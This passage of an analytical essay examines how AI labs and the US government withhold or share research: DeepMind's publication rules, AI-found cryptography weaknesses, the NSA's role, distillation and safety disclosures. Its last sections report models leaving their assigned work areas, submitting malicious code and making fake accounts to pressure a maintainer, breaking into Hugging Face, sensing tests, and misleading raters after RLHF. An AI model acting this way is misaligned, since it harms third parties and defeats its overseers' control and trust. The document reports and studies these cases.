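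DeepMind had still disclosed far more than OpenAI did about GPT-4. The paper identified the training data, all of it from public sources, and came with pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the algorithms that a programmer can turn into working software. Wankowicz and colleagues expected writing that software to take months. Other groups did write it, and some of their models came close to matching AlphaFold 3. Withholding the code therefore gave Isomorphic a head start but did not stop competitors from building similar models.

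Nature defended its decision in an editorial. Private companies fund most of the world's research and do not publish it in reviewed journals, so the editors thought it was important to work with companies that were willing to submit papers. Critics replied that Nature was holding academics to a stricter standard than companies. Their criticism has merit, since a reviewer who can't run the software has to take much of the paper on trust. But the editors were right that a company can stop submitting papers.

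Isomorphic later chose that option. In February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a more powerful system for designing drugs, in its own 27-page technical report. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company has no plans to reveal how the system works. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is building open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance and added that "we know nothing of the details". The protest may have had nothing to do with this. Isomorphic's deals with drug companies, which could be worth billions of pounds, were reason enough for secrecy.

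### Google DeepMind's delayed papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) said the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The aim was to protect the company's lead. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind stopped some papers completely, including some with sensitive information about its Gemini models.

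One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-4 on it. In 2018 Karpathy warned Musk that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google for free, but five years later OpenAI had the leading chatbot, built on Google's design. Google's managers had good reason to regret publishing the paper, although it greatly benefited the rest of the world.

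The Financial Times also reported that the rules held up work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). If the weakness is a security flaw that engineers are still fixing, a short delay is ordinary coordinated disclosure. Once they have fixed it, further delay protects only the company's reputation. If they can't fix it, customers have even more reason to want to know about it.

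DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. This could be true even if DeepMind published hundreds of papers but withheld the few that rivals most wanted.

Most of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, but a researcher had made a similar complaint under his own name a month earlier. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he was leaving DeepMind after seven years of studying how people can attack AI models. He believed that research on security flaws should be "open by default" and that DeepMind's leaders disagreed. He wrote that getting papers approved had become much harder over several years, and that he had been able to publish only by pushing his papers through regardless of the rules. He did not describe particular papers, so outsiders can't judge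 whether DeepMind had good reasons for obstructing them.

Google removed its commitment to share research "responsibly" in February 2025, two months before the newspaper's report. If Carlini is right that approval to publish had been getting harder for several years, DeepMind was restricting papers while the commitment was still in force. This probably didn't break the commitment, which set no minimum amount of sharing and left Google to decide what was responsible.

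DeepMind may have lost some staff because of its restrictions. Nolan reported figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks researchers' careers through public information. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules.

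Zeki's other figures make this explanation doubtful. Anthropic's policy is to keep its capabilities research secret, but it hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025 and was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. Staff gave Nolan other reasons for leaving, such as low morale, cash offers from rivals, and shares in companies about to go public. Some researchers surely do mind secrecy. Carlini moved to Anthropic partly because he expected he could publish his security work there. But if a lab can attract most of the people it wants without publishing its methods, it no longer has the main commercial reason labs had for openness in 2016.

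The restrictions had not eased noticeably by 2026. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, based on an interview that January with DeepMind's chief executive, described companies withholding research they might once have shared, which slowed the exchange of ideas. Each company benefits from its own secrecy even though it loses from its rivals', so none has much reason to stop first. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff over legally binding limits on what they could say. If those limits cover unpublished research, they also make it harder for outsiders to learn what DeepMind is withholding.

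### Does safety need secrecy to pay for it?

Labs can defend commercial secrecy by arguing that it pays for safety work. To study the most advanced models, researchers need a lab that can afford to build them, and a lab that gives away its methods may not earn enough to keep up. OpenAI made part of this argument in 2020, when it listed safety among the things that selling access to its models would fund. An analysis from Imperial College London suggests that OpenAI is under strong pressure to keep investing in expensive proprietary technology to stay ahead, because training costs may rise disproportionately as models grow.

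The Charter gives this defence some support. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to need substantial resources for its mission and that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence. A reader could conclude that whatever keeps OpenAI solvent and near the cutting edge serves the Charter's purpose.

The Charter's publication clause is harder to reconcile with competitive withholding. OpenAI's leaders knew they would need money, and they had discussed the danger of helping Google for free about ten weeks before they issued the Charter, yet they named only safety and security as reasons to publish less. Being on the cutting edge also doesn't require being ahead of everyone. OpenAI promised in the Charter to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first, so it could imagine a good outcome in which someone else led.

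The defence also doesn't justify every secret. Suppose a secret method earns a lab an extra $1 billion, and the lab spends 5% of its income on safety research. Of the extra money, $50 million goes to safety research and $950 million to everything else, including work on more capable models. This makes people safer only if the safety research can keep up with the rest. Bostrom argued that a developer with a six-month lead has time for six months of safety work, but a lab that uses those months to build its next model gains no safety from them.

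DeepMind restricted its papers despite having Google's financial backing. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists pursue open-ended research without worrying as much about revenue, which led to major discoveries. Google could easily have paid for safety research without the extra income from secrecy, so DeepMind has to defend the restrictions by arguing that being ahead is valuable.

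Labs can sometimes release their work and still earn revenue from it. When OpenAI planned its return to open-weight models in 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks, who saw a commercial reason for it. A bank that won't send its data to OpenAI might still run an OpenAI model on its own computers. A lab could also publish a method and patent it, though it would struggle to prove that a rival had used the method in private.

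The defence works best for secrets that earn a lot of money, and only while they do. It justifies selling access to GPT-3 fairly well. It might also have justified hiding GPT-4's training method in March 2023, when competitors were trying to catch up. It would not justify hiding the method after newer models had made it useless to competitors. A lab that accepted this limit would set a date for publication.

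OpenAI openly cited competition as a reason for withholding details in the GPT-4 report. It could also have added that reason to the Charter's clause on publishing at any time since.

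## Withholding for national security

The publication clause in OpenAI's Charter allows for "security concerns", which can include a country's security, so withholding research for national security is easier to justify under the Charter than withholding it to stay ahead of competitors. When OpenAI was deciding whether to release GPT-2, it worried about spammers and propagandists, and anyone could judge whether the worry made sense. But when the concern is national security, the feared user is a rival state, some of the evidence is secret, and the government may take part in the decision.

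A rival state has its own mathematicians and computers, so a lab deciding whether to withhold a discovery has to estimate how soon that state would make it independently. The best evidence often comes from spies, and an intelligence agency can't publish it without endangering them. Outsiders may therefore never be told more than that the government was worried.

The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American government communications and breaks other countries' codes. A weakness in a widely used code threatens those communications and helps the agency break foreign codes, so the NSA could want secrecy for either reason.

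Withholding research for national security was mostly a theoretical problem for AI labs until 2026, when their models became good at cryptography, the mathematics used to keep messages private and prove who sent them.

### Three sets of cryptography results

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had worked out. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, used to prove that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone builds one large enough. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering HAWK as a future standard, and experts had been reviewing it for two years.

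Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK at 2³⁸, about 67 million times less than the expected 2⁶⁴. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore the lost security but remove much of what made the scheme attractive. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing, and the researcher guiding it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

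The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles a message by repeating the same operation, ten times in the version Anthropic studied. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. The model made the best attack of its kind on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, mainly by removing the need to try 256 possible values at one stage. The attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take more than a million billion years at a billion messages a second.

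Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners. It then published both papers, code that demonstrates the HAWK attack, and the model's reasoning when it found the main idea for the AES attack. It did not publish the model, which *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) described as still unreleased. Anthropic held back details of some other results, such as an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of a cipher called LEA, because it had not finished checking them. Two researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack. Delaying publication to check results is ordinary scientific practice, and it will probably become more common as models produce results faster than people can check them.

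On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main new standards for withstanding quantum computers, are lattice-based. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack runs on a quantum computer and works on certain lattices with extra structure.

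The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break either standard, though it expected the attack to improve (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, November 2026). Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wrote that threatening today's systems this way would take quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

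Five days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced a more serious discovery in much less detail. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the new NIST standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

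| Findings | Were the systems in use? | What an attacker would need | What the labs published |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK (July) | No | For the smallest version, a feasible amount of computing | The attack, with working code |
| Reduced AES (July) | The full cipher was, the weakened version was not | An impossible number of chosen messages | The attack and some of the model's reasoning |
| Lattices (November) | Yes, and their use was spreading | A quantum computer far beyond any in existence | Four papers |
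| Other current cryptography (December) | Yes | Not disclosed | A warning without the methods |

### Why Anthropic published some attacks and withheld others

Publishing the attack on HAWK was easy to justify because nobody relied on the scheme, so publication exposed nobody, and NIST had asked for public comment to find such flaws before adopting one. Publishing the AES attack was also harmless, because it does not work on the version of AES that people use.

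The lattice papers show that a lab can reasonably publish an attack that bears on systems in use. Secrecy would have kept designers from applying the result immediately, for example by choosing larger keys, while attackers can't use it until someone builds a machine that doesn't yet exist. Most people are also still moving to the new standards, and a possible weakness is easier to address before the move than after it.

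With the December findings, attackers may be the ones who could act sooner. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This suggests that an attacker with many ordinary computers might not have to wait for a quantum computer.

Defenders, on the other hand, need a lot of time. The December weaknesses are in the mathematics, so everyone has to change to a system that uses different mathematics. Programmers can't patch them as they can the flaws Mythos Preview found in cryptographic software earlier in 2026, which came from programming mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own change to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. They employ some of the best engineers in the world, so a hospital or a small bank will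 probably take longer.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule of thumb for quantum computers that is useful here as well. Let m be the number of years it takes to replace a system, s the number of years its messages must stay secret, and a the number of years until an enemy can break it. There is a problem if

m + s > a

How long data must stay secret matters because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a hospital needs two years to change systems and its records must stay private for 20. A record it sends on the last day before the change is safe only if nobody can break the old system for the next 22 years. Publishing the method of attack could shorten the time until someone can break it. A public warning gets people to start changing systems sooner, so they finish sooner, and it helps attackers much less. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had a good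 reason to announce the weaknesses but not explain them.

The same reasoning makes it hard to say when they should publish. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the details can be published once most people have installed the fix. Here, a method published in 2030 could still expose messages recorded in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a date for moving their own systems, but no date for publishing the method or reconsidering whether to publish it. They could at least commit to reviewing the decision every year, which would reveal nothing to an attacker.

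A warning without details has drawbacks too. Rivals learn that there is something to find, which in mathematics can make finding it much easier. The public has to guess how bad the problem is. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, described weeks of rumour about what the labs had found, some of it unfounded. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the US government's warning on December 2.

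Outsiders cannot check the findings, but they have some confirmation of them. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat, according to the same article. Whitehouse does not work for either company, so his statement is better evidence than the companies' own word. But the centre is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency and has much the same interests as the NSA.

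In July Anthropic had asked how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness with immediate effects on real systems, and said the answer would need input from universities, government and industry. It also wrote that the HAWK and AES attacks were the strongest it had found, so it presumably found the more serious weaknesses later. Within about four months it had an answer in practice, which government and industry helped to shape, but there is little public sign that universities did.

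### The NSA and the reported pause

Governments can ask labs to pause research as well as to withhold findings. VandeHei reported on December 6 that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. The Trump administration asked the labs to pause the work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs had agreed.

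The same day Reuters reported, citing two anonymous sources, that all three had. According to its story, which appeared as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering rules for the future:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
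- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in codes.
- The NSA would get the first look at any important finding.

Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Google and Anthropic did not comment. OpenAI referred reporters to the joint statement, in which the companies said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This commitment is narrower than a pause in research. Anthropic published its lattice papers during the reported pause, so whatever the arrangement was, it evidently did not block all of the company's research publications.

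The NSA responded publicly on December 8, saying it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), another Reuters report, treated the statement as an apparent reply to the stories about the pause. The denial is hard to reconcile with Reuters' account of research at a standstill, unless the agency meant that its help speeds up technology as a whole.

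On a December 6 podcast, Sam Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it, and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. He did not say that OpenAI had stopped any research, but his remarks make it more likely that the government was doing more than giving advice.

Promises about publishing also apply less clearly to a pause in research than to a decision to withhold a paper. If OpenAI never does the research, it has nothing to publish and hasn't broken the Charter's publication clause on any reading, but the public still learns less. A count of withheld papers would miss this loss, because there would be no papers to count.

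### Would slowing the research help?

Goldwasser welcomed closer cooperation between labs, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepted that they should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but she objected to slowing discovery itself. She argued that people trust modern codes because researchers have spent decades publicly trying to break them. She also argued that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs, so slowing legitimate research leaves adversaries free to find the same weaknesses. Her article disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

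Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement. If the reports of a pause are right, both companies had already stopped or slowed this research at the government's request when they publicly endorsed her case against doing so. Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News, interpreted the statement as a hint of tension behind the scenes.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, secrecy can't protect people for as long as they need. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, who knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone, may not finish replacing their own systems until the middle of 2027, about seven months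 after their announcement.

The estimate is not conclusive, though. A Chinese lab with an equally good model would still have to look in the right place and use enough computing power. A 90-day delay also has some value if defenders are moving fast at the time.

The risk of theft is the best argument for a pause, and Goldwasser doesn't fully answer it. A foreign government that steals a finished attack doesn't have to discover it, and it can't steal an attack the lab hasn't developed. But if the lab pauses, its defenders don't know about the weakness either, and an enemy who finds it independently can use it for years against people who think they are safe. Which danger is greater depends on how good the lab's security is and how close the enemy is to the same result. The NSA may know more about both than anyone else, but it can't show its evidence.

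The argument favours a compromise of continuing the research in a few well-guarded places, telling people what to replace, and keeping the method secret. The companies' joint statement describes roughly this approach.

The NSA has previously tried a gentler, voluntary form of review for cryptography papers. In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing serious work on codes, until then mostly a government subject, and the agency worried that foreign governments would learn from it. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers who disagreed could publish anyway. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government had put a secrecy order on one of his patent applications in 1978, then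 lifted it after protests.

Giving the NSA a first look at new findings would resemble that scheme if companies could still refuse its requests. Requiring security clearances would go much further, because the government would decide who could do the research at all. A source told Reuters that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, leaving them unable to read it. AI companies also have more reason than a professor to agree to a voluntary request, because they want government contracts and need the government's goodwill when they release new models.

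### The unpublished framework for testing models

The US government's role extends beyond cryptography. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a process for evaluating the most powerful AI models. According to the *CAISI Letter* (2026), posted on Senator Ted Budd's website that month, the order called for classified tests of how well models can hack and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. The *CAISI Letter* pointed out that leading labs regularly work with outside testers and that publishing the results helps later researchers.

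On August 4 the White House presented a voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, who agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its terms, based on people familiar with it and other reports. The framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security, though one source said that neither criterion was clearly defined. A company can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. During the review, the company's own staff may have only limited access to the model.

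By late August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). VandeHei later wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several models, which he did not identify, and that this was "like a secret regulatory regime".

Publishing a test of hacking ability could show attackers which skills the government considers most dangerous, and a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. These are reasons to hide the questions, but they don't explain why the government should hide who runs the review, which models it covers or how a company can appeal. Two groups that don't usually make similar complaints have both criticized the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that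 campaigns for stronger AI rules, objected that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually prefers lighter regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime".

This secrecy makes the labs' explanations less useful. If a company delays a model, outsiders already have to guess whether it was worried about safety or competitors. Now the government may have asked for the delay, and the company might not be free to say so. If the NSA's director also withholds an assessment from the developer, the company may not know the full reason.

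### Theft and distillation

Labs have two main worries about foreign competitors getting their work without permission. One is theft, in which a spy or hacker takes weights, code or unpublished research. The other is distillation, in which a competitor sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Reasoning text is especially useful for this because it shows the steps as well as the answer.

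The risk of theft gives a lab good reason to guard its secrets, but less reason to keep so many. A lab that has published a method loses nothing when somebody steals the description. The risk of theft therefore supports secrecy only where publishing the information would do harm, and the lab still has to show that it would. The danger is clearer for weights, because a thief could remove the model's safety training.

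Anyone who can buy access to a model can try to distill it, so keeping the weights private does not prevent distillation, and withholding a research paper would do little to stop it. Limiting or monitoring use does help, for example by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the model's raw reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. A lab can take these measures and still publish its research.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. The three companies keep most of their technical work from each other, but they cooperated here against a shared competitor.

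American officials describe distillation by Chinese companies as a matter of national security and trade. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his office viewed it as a form of intellectual-property theft. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese labs. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Some labs could publish evidence, such as the number of questions they traced to each competitor, but this would reveal something about how they detect such questions.

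Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead in practice to restrictions on open-weight models in general, including those built independently. It can be hard to prove where a model's training data came from. If a government banned every model that might have been trained on an American model's outputs, an honest developer with incomplete records could have trouble proving that its model was built independently.

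### The dispute over open-weight models

Chinese labs have released many of the leading open-weight models, and in the summer of 2026 American officials and companies argued about how to respond. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. The United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time, so it was unclear what those standards would be.

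OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's Amodei worried that nobody can take back released weights, but said he did not support a ban. OpenAI described open models as a way of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that it had not spelled out. It also said that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness".

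David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who said such warnings could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. The charge is plausible because open-weight models are often much cheaper to use, and OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to them. A $10 million testing requirement would be a small expense for either company but could bankrupt a start-up that had hoped to give its model away.

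There is some evidence against the charge in Anthropic's case. The company endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required AI companies, including Anthropic, to have independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports of the results and penalties for companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those requirements. A company that wanted only to burden its competitors might accept some burden itself, but it would have little reason to ask for regular public reports on its own models.

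The federal framework doesn't look like a simple case of regulatory capture either. Nolan reported that it appeared to leave out open-weight models, so their developers would face fewer obstacles than OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of those developers were still unhappy, because customers might prefer a closed model that seemed to have the government's approval. The exclusion also left out the Chinese models that most worried U.S. officials.

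National security is a stronger reason to restrict the release of American models than the use of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped an American company from releasing the weights of a dangerous model, it could keep them from China, at least until somebody stole them or built an equivalent. Stopping Americans from using a Chinese open-weight model might protect them from hidden flaws or a foreign government's influence, but the Chinese government would still have the model.

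Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify open weights much more freely than closed models. American labs could reduce researchers' dependence on Chinese models by releasing more open-weight models of their own, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Meta with Muse Spark Open. A government that wants its researchers to stop using Chinese models therefore has a national-security reason to encourage domestic labs to release open weights.

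## The promise to share safety research

In its Charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less of its ordinary research over time, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would matter more as a result. A lab that followed this plan would publish less about how it builds its models but keep publishing what it learns about their dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic have done this to a considerable extent, and it has sometimes hurt their reputations. But each company decides which of its findings count as safety research, and the findings that reveal the most about the dangers would often also help a rival.

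### Where safety research ends

Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and finding out whether they do. Much of it is also capabilities research, because it makes the systems more useful in general. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings to train a model.

In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r that predicts these choices. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

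P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally, the developers train the original model by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. Safety researchers were interested because most of what people want from a machine is like that. In 2022 OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. A method from safety research had done more for customers than a hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI also used RLHF to make ChatGPT.

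Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, replaces many human ratings with written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it, and Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then judges pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace people's ratings of harm. The resulting model was less harmful than one trained with RLHF alone, and less evasive because it explained its objections instead of simply refusing. Anthropic also needed fewer people to read unpleasant text, which saves money.

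In its 2023 statement of views, Anthropic classed both methods as safety research, under the heading "alignment capabilities", and gave three reasons. Later safety techniques depend on them, and Constitutional AI would not have been possible without RLHF. The methods also make models more honest and easier to correct, so the models can help with safety research. If alignment work makes models more valuable, other developers have a reason to invest in it.

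Critics reply that RLHF mainly solved a commercial problem. A language model is awkward to use after its first stage of training, and RLHF helped turn it into a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted, which paid for more powerful models. Critics also doubt that RLHF makes models safe, because it rewards whatever satisfies the rater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check answers from a model before and after RLHF. The training made the model more persuasive but no better at the tasks. People approved incorrect answers 24% more often on reading questions and 18% more often on programming.

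Anthropic's first reason seems right, since researchers did build one method on the other. The third reason is close to the critics' complaint. If a company learns that alignment work makes its models more valuable, it may do more alignment work, but it will probably also build more models. Anthropic's definitions don't settle the matter either, because they count anything that "improves reinforcement learning algorithms" as capabilities research, and one could describe Constitutional AI that way.

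In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability and the computing power used to train it, so a lab could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. They proposed a stricter standard, under which work counts as safety research only if researchers can measure its goals separately from general ability.

This test works well when a lab wants credit for making its models safer, but less well for a promise to publish. RLHF might fail it, and a lab could then keep a similar technique secret even though other developers would need it to make their own models behave. A lab may also prefer a broad definition when it wants its safety programme to look large and a narrow one when it has to share the results. It would be fair to hold a lab to one definition for both purposes. Anthropic has called Constitutional AI safety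 research, so under that rule it could not classify a successor as capabilities research and keep it secret.

### Results the labs have shared

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for unsafe behaviour, and both published their findings on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some outer safeguards on its own models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

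Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

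A company rarely publishes a finding that a competitor's product behaves better than its own, so the exercise is good evidence that both were willing to share awkward results. They gave up fairly little, though, because the models were already on sale and customers could have run many similar tests. Anthropic had not tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released about three weeks before the results came out. The companies were also still competing hard. At the start of that month, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

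OpenAI later started a blog for its alignment researchers. Its opening post, *Hello World*, describes the blog as a kind of lab notebook for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper", and for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". This is roughly what the Charter predicted, since OpenAI is sharing safety research outside traditional publishing. It also means that some safety research had been going unpublished, probably more for lack of time than because anyone wanted to hide it. As with RLHF, it is not always clear what counts as safety research. One of the blog's first posts described an automated reviewer for AI-written code, and OpenAI also offered that reviewer to customers as part of its programming tool.

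The most useful disclosures of 2026 are probably the ones about the labs' own failures. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside its assigned work area in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The tests deliberately made the area easy to leave. Anthropic also disclosed a problem that a company interested only in advertising the improvement would have left out. The new model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

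Other disclosures were less voluntary. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic published its own assessment in October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That is commendably blunt, but the institute was publishing its own investigation, so Anthropic could not have kept the incident quiet. OpenAI was in much the same position when its model broke into Hugging Face, because Hugging Face knew about the break-in. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported in August that both companies had disclosed cases of their advanced models going rogue.

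The 3.1% figure is therefore better evidence of openness than either incident, because nobody outside Anthropic could have supplied it. But a failure rate only shows other developers that improvement is possible. To do the same, they would need to know how Anthropic cut the rate from 39% to 3.1%, and that knowledge might be very useful to a competitor.

### Results the labs have kept back

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. He was also a lead author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which suggested reviewing some research for risk before publishing it. When he left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that "the constraints have become too much" for him. He explained that OpenAI had become so prominent, and checked its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He still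 considered some limits reasonable in a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's.

Brundage did not say which papers OpenAI had stopped or delayed, and he may have wanted to write about subjects that would make any employer cautious. Still, his field was policy, one of the three kinds of research that the Charter expected to become more important to share. His complaint is also harder to attribute to ignorance of how companies work than an outsider's would be, because he had helped write the rules.

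In December 2025, Wired reported, citing four people, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as lost jobs. It also reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

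Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, it should "build solutions, not just publish research". OpenAI told Wired that its economists did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption, and that it had expanded the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist.

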